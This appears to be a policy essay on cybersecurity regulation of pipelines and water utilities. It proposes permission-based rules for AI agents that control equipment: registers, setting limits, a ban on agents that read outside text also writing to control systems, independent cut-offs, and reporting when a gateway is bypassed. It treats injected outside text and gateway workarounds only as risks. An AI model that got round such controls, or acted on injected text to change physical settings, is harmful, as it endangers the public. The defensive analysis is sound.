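In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the US east coast. The group got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, although the group had not taken over the pumps. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-east.

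The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security in the United States. Congress has authorized it to issue urgent security directives without the usual public consultation. Within three weeks of the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents and appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. A longer directive in July required specific technical measures.

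Companies complained that some of these measures suited office computers better than pipelines. In 2022 the TSA rewrote the directive to require results and let each operator propose how to achieve them, subject to TSA approval. Operators had to keep the pipeline running safely even if intruders compromised the business network, control access to critical systems, monitor those systems and fix software flaws.

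The access section of the 2022 directive is close to a permission rule because it requires operators to manage access rights by least privilege and separation of duties, and to limit shared accounts. A pipeline company that gave an agent access to a critical system would have to apply those requirements to the agent, and the TSA could inspect the result.

The directive sets no limits on the values a user may enter, and it does not treat reading outside email and changing a valve as a dangerous combination. The operator decides which systems are critical, subject to the TSA's review. The TSA has to renew its directives regularly, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would also cover some railways and bus companies.

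### Water and the EPA's withdrawal

The EPA had no comparable emergency power, so in March 2023 it tried to use existing drinking-water rules. Under these rules, states regularly inspect water systems in visits called sanitary surveys. The EPA issued a memorandum saying that these surveys must now include the cybersecurity of operational technology. On this reading, a state that found a serious weakness would have to make the utility fix it.

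Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new rule without the public consultation the law requires, and that the cost would fall heavily on small systems. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never decided whether the EPA's reading of the law was correct.

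A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and other automated systems, certify to the EPA that they have done so, and review the assessment every five years. An agent that can change the chemical dose belongs in that assessment, but the law doesn't specify what the utility must do about it.

In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of this law. Some used default passwords, and some had a single login for all staff.

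Three differences explain much of the contrast with pipelines. The TSA had a specific power to act quickly, a shutdown that millions of people had noticed, and about 100 companies to deal with, while the EPA had a contested reading of an old rule and tens of thousands of water systems, most of them small. A permission rule for waterworks would probably need an act of Congress or a full rulemaking. A bill that Representative Rick Crawford introduced in 2025 offers one model. It would let an industry body write cybersecurity standards for larger water systems, with EPA approval, much as NERC does for electricity.

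### New proposals in 2026

The federal AI bills of 2026 mostly target developers. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the Frontier Act would limit the permissions a utility gives its own agent. Executive Order 14409 offers operators help with cybersecurity tools but does not regulate their agents.

States have gone further in some areas. New York has ordered utilities to report their AI use twice a year, which will give its regulator a first picture of the AI they run. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly protects people's freedom to use computing power, but it also requires anyone who deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The operator writes that policy itself, so it could be thorough or very thin.

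### What a permission-based rule would add

A permission-based rule would start from the access an operator gives an agent. The controls in earlier sections suggest five elements for such a rule. Most have a partial precedent, shown here with what it lacks.

| Element | Closest existing duty | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Register of connected agents | National registers of high-risk infrastructure AI under the EU AI Act | A list of each agent's permissions and their limits |
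| Permission ceilings | Order limits under Rule 15c3-5, least privilege in the pipeline directive | Limits on physical settings |
| Banned combinations | Separation of duties in the pipeline directive | A ban on reading outside text while controlling equipment |
| Independent limits | Nuclear protection rules | A general duty outside nuclear and other hazardous plants |
| Incident reports | Reporting under NIS2 and the pipeline directives | Clear coverage of near misses and of mistakes that involve no intruder |

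The operator would keep a register of each agent's supplier, model version, permissions with their ranges and expiry dates, and the employee responsible. This is the cheapest element, because a utility needs this information anyway to know what it has connected. An inspector can compare the register with the accounts on the control system, but an agent that uses an employee's login won't appear as an agent in either. A national register would also be a list of targets for attackers. Operators could instead keep the detailed records on site and send the regulator only the model, the supplier and the types of permission, which would still show how many waterworks depend on one company.

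A regulator can't choose the right chlorine range for every plant. It could set a few outer limits, such as a ban on agents changing alarm settings or shutdown systems, and require each operator to set and justify its own range within them. An inspector can test these limits by requesting a forbidden value. A small plant may have no test system, but staff could switch the dosing pump to manual control for ten minutes and run the test on the real controller. The larger risk is that a utility copies a wide range from the supplier's manual and writes a brief justification. Publishing typical ranges for similar plants would make that easier to spot.

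A ban on combining certain permissions is easy to write but may deprive the operator of a useful function. A narrow version would bar any agent that can read text from outside the organisation from writing to a control system. It would catch the waterworks agent that holds both (b) and (d), and an inspector could check compliance from the register. It would also rule out designs such as CaMeL, which let an agent read email but prevent the text from determining its actions. The rule could allow exceptions for such designs, but then an inspector would have to judge the software as well as the permissions. At a small utility, one person may read email and watch the dosing screen on the same computer, so an agent that operates that computer would hold the forbidden combination from its first day.

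Independent limits cost the most and give the strongest protection. Suppose a separate chlorine sensor and cut-off cost $40,000 to install and $5,000 a year to maintain (invented figures). Over ten years, that averages $9,000 a year, or about 4.5 cents per person annually in a town of 200,000 and $4.50 in a town of 2,000. A small town could instead rely on a smaller pump or a day tank. Inspectors can test all of these by hand.

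The hard part of incident reporting is deciding what to report. If every refused request counted and the gateway refused 0.3% of an agent's legitimate requests, as at the cloud provider that Microsoft's researchers studied, an agent making 600 requests a day would produce about two reports daily, and regulators would soon stop reading them. A better rule would require a report whenever an action outside the agent's limits goes through, a way around the gateway is found, or an independent device has to step in. Developers need the same duty to report, as the Medicare intrusion showed.

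Together, these duties would be heavy for a utility with three employees, but they would apply only when an operator chose to connect an agent, and the expensive ones only when the agent could act on equipment. A small utility whose agent only reads the sensor history (a) would need little more than an entry in the register. The EPA's memorandum, by contrast, would have affected every system that states survey, whether or not it had bought anything new.

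Small utilities are short of staff, so they may have the most to gain from an agent that can act, but they may not be able to afford the safeguards. Several towns could share a gateway and an engineer to run it, or a supplier could sell an agent with the limits already built in. Sharing reduces the cost per town but creates a single point of attack, as it did for the software companies affected by the theft of Drift's tokens.

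### Which operators should a rule cover?

Any such rule has to define the systems it applies to, and "critical infrastructure" may be the wrong term for them. *Critical Risks*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that the category is far too broad to regulate.

The main US definition of critical infrastructure, from 2001, covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Officials used it to build a network for sharing information about threats, and a broad definition suited that purpose. The resulting sixteen sectors include cosmetics, bookbinding supplies, casinos and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. According to the Mercatus Center, three of the sectors account for more than half the economy by government figures, although sectors this broad may overlap.

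Mercatus expects three problems if Congress attaches AI rules to this list. Officials would have to choose priorities without guidance from the law, companies would not know whether the rules applied to them, and a rule meant for power stations could cover most of the economy. A 2023 bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar tried to avoid this by covering only AI that significantly affected the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. Mercatus points out that this wording might still include a driverless taxi or the cooling system in a data centre. It recommends that Congress write a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure, an idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber security.

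The criticism of the sector list is convincing. A law that required a perfume company to register its email assistant as critical infrastructure would waste time. The short list is an incomplete answer, because it would probably leave out small waterworks. Each matters little to the national economy, but a chemical overdose at any of them could injure thousands of people, and several hundred might rely on the same agent. The EU's list of critical entities has the same weakness, since it can include one town's waterworks and leave out another's with identical pumps.

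A permission-based rule could instead apply to any agent that can change equipment whose failure could kill or seriously injure people outside the site, or interrupt an essential service for more than a set number of customers. It would not cover the perfume company's email assistant, but it would cover an agent controlling a tank of toxic chemicals at the same company. Someone would still have to decide whether to include driverless taxis, and road-safety regulators are better placed to do that. Checking whether an agent is covered would be harder than consulting a list of names, so small operators would need a short published checklist.

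Mercatus also asks whether lawmakers should write rules specifically for AI or strengthen security for all technology. For some of the five elements, the broader approach is better. One of the incidents it cites happened in February 2021 at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where someone raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An employee noticed the change and reversed it before it affected the water. Mercatus describes an attack by intruders, but the FBI later said it could not confirm one, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake. A controller that rejected values far above normal would have blocked the change whether it came from an intruder, an employee or an AI agent.
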